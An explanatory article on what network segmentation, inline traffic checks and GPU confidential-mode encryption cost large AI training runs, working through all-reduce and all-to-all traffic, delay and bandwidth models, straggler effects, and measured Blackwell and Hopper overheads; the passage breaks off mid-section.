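# What network segmentation and encryption cost large AI training runs

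## What do the chips in a training run send each other, and what can be put in the way?

Training a large AI model means running one calculation across thousands of chips. Most are GPUs (graphics processing units), which do many multiplications in parallel, and during training they exchange data many times a second over a data center's cables and switches. That data is valuable to a thief because it includes pieces of the model and traces of the training text. Operators can protect it by dividing the network into closed parts, checking traffic as it passes, and encrypting it. Each of these measures adds something to the path between the chips that can delay the data, and a chip does no useful work while it waits. How much the measures slow training depends on what the chips send, how often, and over which links.

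### One training step

A language model is a long list of numbers, called parameters or weights, arranged in layers. It reads text as tokens, which in English average about three quarters of a word. *The Life of a Token* (Avesani, Gu and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on the traffic of training runs, divides a training step into four phases. In the forward pass, the tokens run through the layers, and the model predicts the next token at each position. The backward pass works from the last layer to the first and computes a gradient for every parameter, which is a number describing how the error would change if that parameter changed slightly. The GPUs repeat both passes on several small batches and add up the gradients, because a full batch of one to ten million tokens rarely fits in memory at once. Then an update shifts every parameter in the direction that lowers the error.

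A single chip could do all this without a network if the model fitted on it. At two bytes per parameter, a model with 100 billion parameters needs 200 GB. According to the tutorial, training takes four to ten times as much memory as the model itself, because the chip must also store gradients, intermediate results and the optimizer's records. NVIDIA's current Rubin GPU has 288 GB. Developers therefore divide the work among chips, and how they divide it determines what crosses the network.

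Data parallelism divides the training examples. Every GPU, or group of GPUs, holds a full copy of the model and works on different text. After the backward pass, the copies have different gradients, and the copies would stop matching if each applied only its own. So the chips run an all-reduce, which sums a block of numbers held by each chip and gives every chip the total. An all-reduce is a collective operation, meaning an exchange in which every chip in a group takes part. The gradient all-reduce happens only once per update, but the block is as large as the model. It is 256 MB for the small model that Avesani and colleagues use as their example, which has 128 million parameters and two bytes per gradient.

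Tensor parallelism cuts each layer into slices and gives each GPU one slice. The GPUs must sum their partial results before the calculation can continue. In the standard scheme, this takes two all-reduces per layer in the forward pass and two more in the backward pass. The GPUs exchange activations, the intermediate results for the tokens being processed, in blocks of about 50 MB in the tutorial's example. With twelve layers, each small batch requires 48 all-reduces. On eight GPUs, with 3 ms of forward computation per layer, the GPUs perform an all-reduce every 1.5 ms during the forward pass.

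(Developers also use pipeline parallelism, which gives successive layers to different GPUs. Each GPU passes its activations to the next one along, and no collective is necessary.)

Expert parallelism is used in mixture-of-experts models, in which only a few of many sub-networks, called experts, process each token. A router scores the experts for every token and picks the best. Because the experts sit on different GPUs, the tokens are sent to them in an all-to-all, a collective in which every chip sends a different piece of data to every other chip. A second all-to-all returns the results to the tokens' original GPUs. The backward pass repeats both in reverse, so *Piper* (2026), which describes a system for training such models, counts four all-to-alls per layer. DeepSeek-V3, a large Chinese open-weight model, has 58 mixture-of-experts layers according to *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts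 Models with Megatron Core* (2026), which works out to 232 all-to-alls for each forward and backward pass of a batch.

Large runs combine these methods, and the traffic of each simply adds to that of the others.

### The two collectives in small numbers

In the simplest all-reduce, every GPU sends its whole block of data to every other GPU. With n GPUs and a block of M bytes, each GPU sends (n−1) × M bytes, which is almost 1.8 GB for eight GPUs and 256 MB. The usual remedy is the ring all-reduce. Lee, Wang and colleagues (2025) describe it for three GPUs in *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training*. Each GPU cuts its block into three chunks and sends only to its neighbor (A to B, B to C, and C to A).

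Suppose A starts with the numbers 1, 2, 3, B with 10, 20, 30 and C with 100, 200, 300. Adding them position by position should give 111, 222, 333. Bold marks the numbers that changed in each round.

| | GPU A | GPU B | GPU C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1, 2, 3 | 10, 20, 30 | 100, 200, 300 |
| Round 1 | 1, 2, **303** | **11**, 20, 30 | 100, **220**, 300 |
| Round 2 | 1, **222**, 303 | 11, 20, **333** | **111**, 220, 300 |
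| Round 3 | **111**, 222, 303 | 11, **222**, 333 | 111, 220, **333** |
| Round 4 | 111, 222, **333** | **111**, 222, 333 | 111, **222**, 333 |

In rounds 1 and 2, each GPU adds the number it receives to its own, until each holds one finished total. In rounds 3 and 4, the GPUs pass the finished totals around the ring, overwriting the partial ones. By the end, each GPU has sent four chunks, each a third of its block, for a total of 4/3 of M.

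The general rule follows directly. Each half of the operation takes n−1 rounds, and in each round a GPU sends M/n bytes, so every GPU sends

2(n−1)/n × M bytes.

With eight GPUs and the 256 MB of gradients, each GPU sends 448 MB. This figure stays below 2M however many GPUs join the ring, but the number of rounds keeps growing, from 14 for eight GPUs to 2,046 for 1,024. No GPU can pass on a sum before its neighbor's chunk has arrived, so a fixed delay added to each message slows the ring in proportion to the number of rounds. A tree-shaped all-reduce moves the same total in about 2 log₂ n rounds, or 20 for 1,024 GPUs, but the links near the root of the tree can become congested. Avesani and colleagues therefore recommend trees for small blocks and rings for large ones.

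Some data-parallel systems run the two halves of the all-reduce separately. Each GPU stores only a share of the parameters and collects the rest just before use. This saves memory but raises traffic to about one and a half times that of plain data parallelism.

In an all-to-all, GPUs exchange pieces of data without adding them together. With four GPUs, for example, each starts with four pieces, one for each destination. If each piece is labeled with its sender and then its destination, piece 23 goes from GPU 2 to GPU 3.

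| | GPU 1 | GPU 2 | GPU 3 | GPU 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 11, 12, 13, 14 | 21, 22, 23, 24 | 31, 32, 33, 34 | 41, 42, 43, 44 |
| After | 11, 21, 31, 41 | 12, 22, 32, 42 | 13, 23, 33, 43 | 14, 24, 34, 44 |

In a mixture-of-experts layer, piece 23 would be the tokens on GPU 2 whose expert sits on GPU 3. Every GPU keeps one piece in four and sends the other three, so the rule is

(n−1)/n × M bytes.

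AWS uses the same two factors, 2(n−1)/n and (n−1)/n, to rate the network performance of its training chips. With eight GPUs and 50 MB of activations, each GPU sends about 44 MB per all-to-all, or 175 MB over the four all-to-alls that a layer needs. This holds if each token goes to a single expert and the router spreads the tokens evenly. If each token goes to K experts, the volume is K times as large. If the router sends more tokens to some experts than to others, the GPUs that hold those experts receive more data and the other GPUs wait for them.

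The two collectives also differ in which GPUs send to which, and this matters to anyone who wants to control connections. In a ring, each GPU sends to one neighbor. In an all-to-all, every GPU sends to all the others, which makes 12 separate flows for four GPUs and 4,032 for 64. *Demystifying NCCL* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2025) reports that version 2.19.1 of the library that runs collectives on NVIDIA's GPUs has no built-in all-to-all, so programs assemble one from a batch of individual sends and receives. A rule that allowed each GPU only a couple of partners would break expert parallelism, which needs the all-to-all, but would not affect the ring.

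### Fast links inside the rack, slower ones between racks

The chips in one server or rack exchange data over a scale-up link, a very fast connection reserved for them, such as NVIDIA's NVLink. A scale-out network connects the servers and racks through cables and switches that run either Ethernet or InfiniBand, a network technology from supercomputing.

For the Vera Rubin NVL72, a rack of 72 GPUs now in full production, NVIDIA lists 3 TB/s of NVLink bandwidth per GPU, nearly seven times the 0.45 TB/s per GPU on the scale-out network. Both figures count traffic in both directions. Older documents list 3.6 TB/s for the same NVLink, but *Nvidia forced to dial back key bandwidth targets on Vera Rubin hardware* (Amir, 2026) reported at the end of October that the company had lowered its targets. For the two earlier generations, Hopper and Blackwell, NVIDIA lists NVLink bandwidth of 900 GB/s and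 1,800 GB/s per GPU. Only half of the Rubin bandwidth is for sending, so the 448 MB of the gradient all-reduce above would need at least 0.3 ms over NVLink and 2 ms over the scale-out network.

Developers therefore normally keep tensor parallelism, with its all-reduces every millisecond or two, on the scale-up link, while data and pipeline parallelism can span servers. Expert parallelism is harder to place, because a model may have more experts than one server can hold. *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* gives figures for DeepSeek-V3 with its experts spread over 64 GPUs. Before any optimization, the all-to-alls took around 20% of training time when all 64 GPUs shared one Blackwell NVLink rack, and 40–60% on Hopper GPUs in separate servers. The chips differ as well as the links, so the network does not explain the whole gap. Still, a security measure that slows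 the scale-out network affects links that are already slower than the scale-up ones.

Training traffic also comes in bursts. The GPUs compute for some milliseconds with the network nearly idle, then all send at once, as fast as the links allow. An encryption engine or firewall that can handle the average rate but not the peak will make every burst take longer.

Most clusters also have a separate network for everything else: loading training data, saving copies of the model, logging, and administrators' access. Avesani and colleagues call this network the frontend and the network between the GPUs the backend. Collectives do not run on the frontend, so checks there do not directly affect them.

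### Why host firewalls miss this traffic

On an ordinary network connection, the operating system handles every packet. A program passes its data to the system's network code, which copies it, wraps it in packets and sends them to the network card. The receiving machine does the same in reverse. A host firewall is a set of rules inside that code, so it can examine each packet. At hundreds of gigabits per second, copying the data and processing the packets become a bottleneck.

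RDMA (remote direct memory access) eliminates both. *Noisy Neighbor* (2025) describes how a program first sets up a connection through the operating system, creating a queue pair (the two queues that form one end of the connection) and registering a region of memory with the network card. After that, the program writes its requests directly to the card, which reads the data from memory and sends it. The receiving card can write the data into the memory registered there without involving that machine's processor. An extension called GPUDirect RDMA lets the card read and write GPU memory in the same way. Because the packets bypass the operating system on both machines, they also bypass any firewall running there.

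Heer, Ramhorst and colleagues (2025) report in *RoCE BALBOA* that RoCE v2, the form of RDMA that runs over routable Ethernet, sends headers and contents unencrypted. Its checks include a key for each region of memory and a sequence number on each packet, but attackers in earlier studies still took over existing connections.

Programs set up connections through the operating system, but the standard Linux kernel, the core of that system, has no hook where an administrator could approve or refuse a single new connection, according to *MTRDMA* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026). The kernel also passes the setup commands to the card without tracking how much of the card's memory each user takes up. *MTRDMA* works around this by putting the check in a software library inside the user's program, where a hostile user can tamper with it. The paper presents this as a way to contain resource use, not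 as a security boundary.

That leaves the network card, the switch and the GPU as places for a control. Heer and colleagues put encryption and a machine-learning packet inspector in the data path of a programmable network card built for 100 Gb/s. The scale-out share of one Rubin GPU is 1,800 Gb/s in each direction, so the design shows where such functions can go, but not that they can keep up with a current training cluster.

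NVLink leaves even fewer places to put anything in the way of traffic, because GPUs on it read and write each other's memory directly, with no network card in between. The technology is also proprietary, so outsiders can hardly inspect its traffic without special equipment.

### Three measures and four threats

Segmentation means dividing a network so that only permitted groups of machines can reach one another. Switches and network cards enforce it with address tables or membership labels. A segment can be as large as a building or as small as one training job. A job boundary is a segment that contains exactly the machines of one job, which can communicate freely with one another.

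An inline check examines traffic along its path and either passes or drops it. It can be as simple as comparing addresses with a list or as elaborate as scanning the contents of every packet.

Encryption makes the data unreadable between sender and receiver. The standard method is AES-GCM, which encrypts the data and attaches a tag that reveals tampering. Lee and colleagues point out that a chip can encrypt many blocks in parallel, but each stage of the tag calculation needs the result of the one before. Some processors and GPUs have a confidential mode, a hardware setting that encrypts whatever leaves the chip so that the machine's operator cannot read it.

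Which of these is worth paying for depends on the attacker.

| Threat | Segmentation | Inline checks | Encryption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another tenant of the same cloud | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| A compromised server inside the run | Partly | Partly | Hardly |
| A tapped cable or switch | No | No | Yes |
| A dishonest operator | No | No | In confidential mode |

Another tenant is a customer who rents machines in the same data center. If the network gives that customer no route to the training machines, the customer can't attack them directly. Encryption alone would hide the data but still let unwanted packets arrive. None of the three measures deals with tenants who share a network card. In a test by Wang and colleagues on a 100 Gb/s link, one tenant opened 100 queue pairs and sent tiny messages, and the other tenant's throughput fell from 91.5 to 3.3 Gb/s even though the link was less than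 half full. The first tenant's connections had pushed the other's out of the card's small internal memory, so the card had to fetch them again for every packet. A developer who rents whole servers, including the network cards, avoids this problem.

A compromised server is a harder case because it is a legitimate member of the run. It is allowed to exchange gradients with its partners and holds the keys to its own connections, so ordinary encryption does not stop an intruder who controls the server from reading or sending traffic over them. Segmentation can keep the intruder from getting beyond the segment. Inline checks may catch traffic that does not look like training, such as a connection to a storage server that the job never uses.

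Segmentation does not stop someone who taps a cable or takes over a switch. A tap bypasses the switches that enforce the boundaries between segments, and a hostile switch can ignore those boundaries. AES-GCM still keeps the contents secret in both cases, and its authentication tag exposes any change to them. The attacker can still delay or drop packets and see which machines exchange data, how much, and when.

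The operator may be a cloud company, one of its employees, or an intruder with administrator rights. Segments and firewall rules give no protection against the operator, who controls both. Lee and colleagues adopt NVIDIA's threat model, in which the adversary controls all the software on the host, including the operating system, and can attach probes to the links between chips. Only the CPU and GPU packages are trusted, so the keys must stay inside them, and every message between two GPUs must be encrypted before it leaves one package and decrypted inside the other. The model excludes attacks that infer secrets from timing or other side effects. NVIDIA now extends this protection from single machines to a whole rack. Its June 2026 datasheet describes one trusted environment for the 36 CPUs, 72 GPUs and NVLink connections of a Vera Rubin NVL72. A run on thousands of GPUs fills many such racks,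 and data passing between them crosses the scale-out network, which the datasheet does not include in that environment.

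## How does a small delay become lost training time?

The time a collective takes has two parts. Every message costs a fixed delay, however little data it carries, and the data itself needs time to pass through the link:

time = (number of rounds × fixed delay) + (bytes ÷ bandwidth).

*The qs Inequality* (2026), a paper on the cost of running mixture-of-experts models, uses this standard model for both all-reduce and all-to-all. Hu and colleagues give approximate values for the fixed delay in NVIDIA's library, which has three ways of sending data. The first takes about 1 µs from one GPU to the next but uses only 25–50% of the link's bandwidth. The second takes 2 µs and uses about 95%, but only on hardware that can write 128 bytes in one piece. The third takes about 6 µs and uses nearly all the bandwidth, and the library normally chooses it for large messages.

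When eight GPUs in a ring all-reduce 256 MB of gradients over Rubin's scale-out network, the 14 rounds add 0.08 ms of fixed delay and transferring the data takes 2 ms, so the total time depends mainly on bandwidth. With 1,024 GPUs in one ring, transferring the data takes only 2.3 ms, but the fixed delay over 2,046 rounds grows to 12 ms and accounts for most of the total.

Security can change either term. A cipher that runs slower than the link lowers the bandwidth, and a lookup before each message raises the delay. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) reports that the GPUs' confidential mode lowers NVLink bandwidth by 10–18% and raises the time for a short write from 3.7 to 14.5 µs. A 13% bandwidth loss and an extra 11 µs of delay are therefore realistic values for an estimate. An extra 11 µs in every round would add 0.15 ms to the ring of eight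 and 23 ms to the ring of 1,024, but only 0.2 ms to a tree of 1,024 GPUs, which needs 20 rounds.

### Only exposed communication lengthens the step

A GPU can often compute while its data is in transit. Exposed communication is the communication time that does not overlap with computation. *Generalized Tensor Parallelism* (Fan, Narayanan and colleagues, 2026) measures it as the total time a GPU runs at least one communication program and no computation.

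Suppose exposed communication makes up a share e of the training step and bandwidth, not delay, determines how long it takes. If a security measure leaves a fraction f of the bandwidth, the same bytes take 1/f times as long. The exposed part grows from e to e/f, and the step becomes longer by

slowdown = e × (1/f − 1).

With 87% of the bandwidth left, communication takes 14.9% longer. If exposed communication makes up 20% of a training step, the step takes 3% longer. If it makes up 50%, the step takes 7.5% longer. In a cluster of 100,000 GPUs, these slowdowns have the same effect as leaving about 2,900 and 7,000 GPUs idle, respectively.

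The formula holds only if the hidden communication stays hidden. A transfer that takes 10 ms, with 8 ms of computation to cover it, has 2 ms exposed. At 87% of the bandwidth, the transfer takes 11.5 ms and the exposed part grows to 3.5 ms. The step loses 1.5 ms, five times the 0.3 ms that the formula predicts. With 12 ms of computation to cover the same transfer, the step would lose nothing. Predicting how much a security measure slows training therefore requires knowing how much spare computation runs alongside each transfer, as well as the exposed share. *The qs Inequality* handles this by giving each kind of collective its own window of computation and counting any communication that does not fit as exposed.

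### What eleven microseconds add up to

Consider a model with 60 mixture-of-experts layers, each with four all-to-alls in a forward and backward pass. If every all-to-all takes 11 µs longer, the pass takes

60 × 4 × 11 µs = 2.6 ms

longer. That is 2.6% of a pass that lasts 100 ms, and 0.26% of one that lasts a second.

Small models are closer to the first case. *Hessian Spectral Analysis at Foundation Model Scale* (2026) treats 100 ms as a realistic training step for a transformer (the standard type of language model) with 32 to 48 layers on eight A100 GPUs. For a large model, the figures in *MegaScale-MoE* (Jin, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) allow a rough estimate. ByteDance's model has 60 layers and 352 billion parameters, and one update on 1,440 GPUs took 4.19 s. Each GPU held four layers, and each copy of the model processed 60 sequences of text per update. If it processed them one at a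 time, with four all-to-alls per layer, each GPU ran 960 all-to-alls per update. An extra 11 µs on each would add about 11 ms, or 0.25%, to the update.

At this message size, lost bandwidth matters more than the extra delay. *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* reports that NVIDIA's optimized code takes 675 µs to send tokens to their experts across 64 Blackwell GPUs. The extra delay would add 11 µs. A 13% loss of bandwidth would add about 100 µs, if bandwidth limits the transfer throughout. Fan and colleagues likewise call the delay term small for typical training messages.

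A small delay adds up when software splits communication into many small collectives. In sharded data parallelism, where each GPU stores only a share of the parameters, the GPUs collect each layer's parameters twice per pass and sum its gradients once. With 32 layers and eight GPUs in rings, that takes 672 rounds, compared with 14 for a single all-reduce. An extra 11 µs per round therefore adds 7.4 ms instead of 0.15 ms. *Hessian Spectral Analysis at Foundation Model Scale* gives 135 ms for the sharded version of its 100 ms step, so the delay would be over 5% of the step if no computation overlapped with it. In a direct test of splitting, without any security measures, Fan and colleagues found that collecting each expert's parameters separately instead of in groups reduced throughput by 8.3% on one model and 3.4% on another.

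The 2.6 ms figure also assumes that each all-to-all incurs the delay only once. A GPU in a group of 64 has 63 partners. If it had to wait 11 µs for each of them in turn, every all-to-all would take 0.7 ms longer and the pass 166 ms longer. According to Hu and colleagues, NVIDIA's library runs these sends in parallel where it can, so the actual delay should be much closer to 2.6 ms. But a check that handled messages one at a time would push it toward 166 ms.

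Hu and colleagues decided against using the delay-and-bandwidth model for a full analysis of the library because too many other things affect the result. For instance, four GPUs in one server behave very differently from four in separate servers. Avesani and colleagues add routing, congestion and job placement. Calculations with the model can distinguish a 0.3% loss of training time from a 3% loss, but they can't replace a measurement on the actual cluster.

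### Why all-to-all is the more sensitive collective

A fixed delay slows a single large ring all-reduce more than a single all-to-all, because each round of the ring has to wait for the one before. Over a whole training step, though, the all-to-alls add more delay. They run hundreds of times per pass, and the experts can't start until their tokens arrive. The gradient all-reduce runs once per update, and most of it can proceed while the backward pass is still computing earlier layers.

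In *HOCCL*, Fei, Zhao and colleagues (2026) divide training traffic into "background" and "foreground". Data- and pipeline-parallel traffic is background, which ordinary schedules overlap with computation. Tensor- and expert-parallel traffic is foreground, because the next operation in the same layer needs its result. On 32 H800 GPUs, they found that foreground traffic hardly overlapped with computation.

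An all-to-all also cuts its data into smaller pieces. With 50 MB of activations and 64 GPUs, each partner receives about 0.8 MB. At 225 GB/s, the scale-out bandwidth of a Rubin GPU in one direction, each piece takes 3.5 µs to send. That is less than the extra delay of 11 µs, so the GPU must keep several messages under way at once or the link will sit idle between them. NVIDIA's library is not built for this pattern. Hu and colleagues explain that its basic operations are tuned for one source and one destination, or up to three in a tree. Jin and colleagues found all-to-all less efficient in practice than ring-based collectives. In their test with the open-weight model Mixtral 8×7B, when each token went to more than six experts, sending every token to every GPU around a ring and discarding the surplus was faster than all-to-all.

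Using more GPUs slows an all-to-all much more when traffic has to cross the scale-out network than when it stays on NVLink. If bandwidth is the only limit, as *HybridEP* (2025) assumes, an all-to-all takes just an eighth longer with 64 GPUs than with 8. *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* reports that, with the standard all-to-all, sending tokens to their experts took 735 µs on 8 Blackwell GPUs and 930 µs on 64, all connected by NVLink. On H100 GPUs, the time rose from 1,265 to 9,164 µs, because a group of 64 no longer fits in one server and most of the traffic has to cross the scale-out network. Losing 13% of the bandwidth would add more than a millisecond to each all-to-all on the 64 H100s, and roughly a tenth of that on the 64 Blackwell GPUs.

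All-to-all traffic can also be uneven, unlike the traffic in a ring all-reduce. If the experts on one GPU receive twice the average number of tokens, the link into that GPU is busy for twice as long, and any loss of bandwidth adds twice as many microseconds there. *RailS* (2025) describes a method of balancing all-to-all traffic. In an emulation that replayed traffic from a training run of Mixtral 8×7B, the method shortened each iteration by up to 18% compared with other methods when the data for each expert started out spread evenly over several GPUs, and by at least 40% when the data started on a single GPU. These figures give an idea of how much time a few overloaded links can take up, though they measure the benefit of balancing rather than the harm done by a security measure.

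### One slow participant holds up the rest

A collective cannot finish until every GPU in the group has joined and sent its data, so a delay on one GPU delays the whole group. Any other groups waiting for that group's results are delayed too.

Rare delays matter for this reason even when the average looks harmless. Suppose a network check normally takes no noticeable time but holds up one GPU in a thousand for a millisecond, independently at each collective. The chance that at least one of n GPUs is late is

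1 − 0.999ⁿ,

which is 6% for a group of 64 and 64% for a group of 1,024. On average, each GPU would lose only 1 µs per collective. But a pass with 240 all-to-alls in groups of 64 would suffer about 15 late collectives and lose 15 ms, where the average suggests a quarter of a millisecond. When testing a firewall or an encryption engine for this work, its slowest responses are more informative than its mean.

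Measurements from large machines show such outliers. *X-MoE* (2025) timed 1,000 all-to-alls at each of several sizes on the Frontier supercomputer. The time was stable between 32 and 256 GPUs and rose sharply beyond that. At 512 and 1,024 GPUs, all-to-alls of more than half a second became more frequent. The suspected cause is congestion from other jobs once traffic leaves the rack. *X-MoE* therefore limited expert groups to 256 GPUs.

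Fan and colleagues separated waiting time from transfer time when running an older NVIDIA system for sharded training on 512 GPUs. In the backward pass, the exposed time for collecting parameters varied between 390 and 932 ms from step to step. Nearly all of that difference was time spent waiting for the last GPU in each group to begin. More bandwidth would not have shortened this wait, and a measure that made the GPUs' start times more irregular would have lengthened it even without reducing bandwidth.

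*Understanding Stragglers in Large Model Training Using What-if Analysis* (Lin, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) is the largest survey of the problem. It covers 3,079 training jobs at ByteDance from the first five months of 2024, each on at least 128 GPUs. The researchers simulated how long each job would have taken if all operations of the same kind had taken equally long. In reality, 42.5% of the jobs ran at least 10% slower than in the simulation, and slow workers (a worker is one GPU and the process that controls it) wasted 10.4% of all GPU-hours. In jobs that took more than three times as long as simulated, fewer than 3% of the workers caused the slowdown. One misconfigured server can cause this kind of delay, and installing an encryption or filtering component on every server adds something else that could be misconfigured.

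Most of the slowness in these jobs came from computation, though, such as when layers were divided unevenly. Communication contributed little, which Lin and colleagues attribute to ample network capacity, a cluster reserved for training, and careful tuning. None of the jobs used expert parallelism, so we can't tell from the survey how often a slow link delays an all-to-all.

### How much communication is exposed in practice

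For dense models, in which every token uses all the parameters, the training time lost to a network delay depends mainly on how developers divide the work. *Analyzing Communication Predictability in LLM Training* (2025) found that data parallelism adds very little to the step time of large GPT models that also use tensor and pipeline parallelism. In *Characterizing the Scalability and Performance of Large-Scale AI Training Under Multi-Tenancy* (2026), however, communication took less than about 10% of the time inside an NVIDIA DGX A100 server, but from 30% to more than 60–80% on supercomputers with only a few servers in use. With plain data parallelism, communication often took more than 70% of the time at larger scales. With sharded data parallelism it stayed under 10%, despite sending more bytes, because parameters are fetched during computation. A security measure that slows the network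 could thus have little effect on one run but greatly slow another on the same machines.

Mixture-of-experts models already spend a larger share of their training time on communication. Jin and colleagues report that communication took 43.6% of the forward pass and 32% of the whole training time for an internal ByteDance model on Hopper GPUs. They rearranged the parallelism and overlapped most of the communication with computation. On the 1,440-GPU run, their system took 4.19 s per update, compared with 7.90 s for the standard open-source software, though better overlap accounts for only part of the gain.

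NVIDIA hides the all-to-alls by running two small batches at once. While one batch's tokens are traveling in its forward pass, the GPU computes the other batch's backward pass. *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* reports that, for DeepSeek-V3 on H100 GPUs, this hid 93% of the expert communication and reduced its share of the step from 30–40% to under 5%. So Fei and colleagues' finding that expert traffic hardly overlaps with computation describes common practice rather than a hardware limit.

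A smaller experiment shows the same effect without any change in the amount of data. *HyperParallel-FSDP* (2026) compares two systems for sharded training on 16 of Huawei's Ascend processor dies. Exposed communication fell from 917 ms of a 3,715 ms step to 255 ms of a 2,587 ms step. But the faster system ran 1,618 separate collectives per step. If the extra 11 µs delayed each collective once, and no computation overlapped the delay, the step would take 18 ms longer, or 0.7%.

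The last column of the table applies the formula for a 13% loss of bandwidth to these shares.

| Source | Model and hardware | Communication's share of the step | Slowdown from a 13% bandwidth loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jin and colleagues | ByteDance mixture-of-experts model, Hopper GPUs | 32% | 4.8% |
| *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* | DeepSeek-V3, H100 GPUs, before overlap | 30–40% | 4.5–6% |
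| Same | Same, with 93% overlap | Under 5% | 0.7% or less |
| *HyperParallel-FSDP* | 16 Ascend dies, older system | 25% | 3.7% |
| Same | 16 Ascend dies, newer system | 10% | 1.5% |
| Fan and colleagues | Shortened DeepSeek-V4-Pro, 256 Blackwell Ultra GPUs | 8% for parameters, 5% for gradients | 1.2% and 0.7% |

The low figures are the least certain because they are for systems that overlap most of their communication with computation and may have little computation left to hide further delays. If the DeepSeek-V3 schedule had no slack, a 13% loss would lengthen its training step by the same number of milliseconds with or without overlap.

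Adding GPUs does not necessarily reduce the throughput of each one by much. Fan and colleagues trained a two-trillion-parameter model on 4,096 and then 12,288 GPUs, with the same amount of work per GPU, and throughput per GPU fell by only 2%. They kept each expert group inside one NVLink rack, so the all-to-all traffic never crossed the scale-out network.

Hidden communication can also slow training. NVIDIA's library uses some of the GPU's processing units to move data, which makes them unavailable for training. Fei and colleagues found that when communication took up about 10% of these units, the forward and backward computation slowed by around 8%. NVIDIA's DeepSeek-V3 schedule reserves 20 units per GPU for communication, which makes the matrix multiplications roughly 20% less efficient. Tao, Bhagia and colleagues at the Allen Institute for AI report in *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient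 and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) that overlap can slow the computation by more time than it hides, and they left two such schemes out of their training system. If encryption makes a hidden transfer last longer, it also occupies these units for longer, so training can slow down even though the exposed share has not changed.

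## What does encryption cost between GPUs in one server?

The 13% bandwidth loss and 11 µs delay in the estimates above are typical of a server with confidential mode switched on. Several teams have timed whole training steps with encryption between the GPUs, and their results range from 11% longer to more than 40 times as long. The most extreme slowdowns come from encryption in software, whereas current GPUs have encryption circuits built into their links.

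### What confidential mode encrypts

Confidential mode joins two protected areas, a confidential virtual machine and the GPU. The virtual machine is a simulated computer whose memory the CPU encrypts so that the operator's software cannot read it. *The Serialized Bridge* (Yin and Wang, 2026) reports that the GPU protects its memory with access rules instead of encryption, so calculations inside it run at almost full speed. On a B300, a Blackwell-generation GPU, Yin and Wang measured 1,570 trillion operations per second in matrix multiplication with confidential mode on and 1,574 trillion with it off.

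Data passing between the two areas travels over PCIe, the standard connection between a CPU and its GPUs. The GPU is not allowed to read the virtual machine's memory. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) describes how the data instead passes through a bounce buffer, an area of memory that both sides can access. The driver encrypts the data and writes it to the buffer, and the GPU copies it from there, checks the tag and decrypts it. Data going back to the CPU takes the same route in reverse.

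The cipher is AES-GCM with a 256-bit key. It also uses a number that changes with every message, so two identical messages look different on the wire. Each side keeps its own count of these numbers, so if an attacker records a message and sends it again, the count no longer matches and the check fails. According to NVIDIA, the driver also encrypts and signs commands from the CPU before they cross PCIe.

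NVIDIA's two latest widely used GPU generations, Hopper and Blackwell, treat NVLink differently. On Hopper, an operator can protect a single GPU, or use a variant called Protected PCIe to cover all eight GPUs in a server and the four switches between them. Protected PCIe leaves NVLink traffic unencrypted, for performance reasons according to NVIDIA, so an attacker who can tap the links or switches could read the gradients. Blackwell encrypts NVLink for up to eight GPUs. According to a reply in the NVIDIA forum thread *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?*, hardware in the links encrypts and decrypts at or near full speed. A customer in the same thread confirmed that the encryption worked on eight B200 GPUs with NVIDIA driver version 590.

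### Slower commands, less bandwidth and longer delays

Two companies measured the separate overheads on Blackwell in 2026. The B200 figures in the table are from *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* by Asad and Grunseid of Confidential.ai. The B300 figures are from *How does NVIDIA Confidential Computing impact inference and training performance?* by Verma and Drean (2026) of Tinfoil, which runs AI models in confidential mode for its customers.

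| Measurement | Hardware | Confidential mode off | On |
|---|---|---|---|
| One command from the CPU | B200 | 3.45 µs | 15.7 µs |
| One command from the CPU | B300 | 7.4 µs | 26 µs |
| Fastest kind of CPU-to-GPU copy | B300 | 55.7 GB/s | 4–11 GB/s |
| All-reduce | Four B200s | 185 GB/s | 156 GB/s |
| All-to-all | Four B200s | 149 GB/s | 130 GB/s |
| Short write to another GPU | B200 | 3.7 µs | 14.5 µs |

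A GPU runs a program only when the CPU sends a command to start it, and one training step can involve thousands of commands. At 26 µs per command, the CPU can start about 38,000 programs a second, compared with 135,000 normally. This does not matter while the GPU runs long programs, because the CPU can send the next commands before they finish. But a GPU that finishes each program in less than 26 µs will have to wait for the next command.

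How long a command takes also depends on how many GPUs the virtual machine has. Asad and Grunseid measured about 31 µs when all eight B200s belonged to one confidential machine. Verma and Drean found that the overhead doubled from one Blackwell GPU to several but stayed about the same on Hopper. They could not explain the increase on Blackwell. Most of the time went into setting up the encryption rather than encrypting.

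Slow copies between CPU and GPU matter less in training, because most of the data moves from GPU to GPU. They do slow down loading and saving a model. Yin and Wang also found that copies that normally run in the background instead make the CPU program wait until they finish.

On the links between GPUs, Asad and Grunseid report a 10% bandwidth loss for both all-reduce and all-to-all, but the bandwidths they list give losses of 16% and 13%, respectively. Verma and Drean measured an 11% loss for large transfers on the B300.

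They also found that each exchange of up to 1 MB took 10–15 µs longer on the B300, in line with the 11 µs for a short write on the B200. But on Hopper-generation H200 GPUs, which send data over NVLink unencrypted, each exchange took 9–13 µs longer, and large transfers lost 6% of their bandwidth. Encrypting the link therefore can't be the main cause of the delay. Verma and Drean attribute it to set-up work that NVIDIA's firmware does each time a GPU starts an exchange with another, but they could not check this because the firmware is closed. If they are right, a ring all-reduce among eight GPUs would incur the delay once instead of in each of its 14 rounds, and would take 11 µs longer instead of 150 µs.

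### Why an emulation made GPT-2 more than 40 times slower

Lee and colleagues studied training before they could get a driver that encrypted traffic among several GPUs, so they wrote their own GPU programs to encrypt and decrypt data and compute the tags. They ran these programs on every message of the gradient all-reduce. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025) describes a similar sequence for GPUs that cannot read each other's protected memory. The sender encrypts the data into a shared buffer, and the receiver copies it from there and decrypts it.

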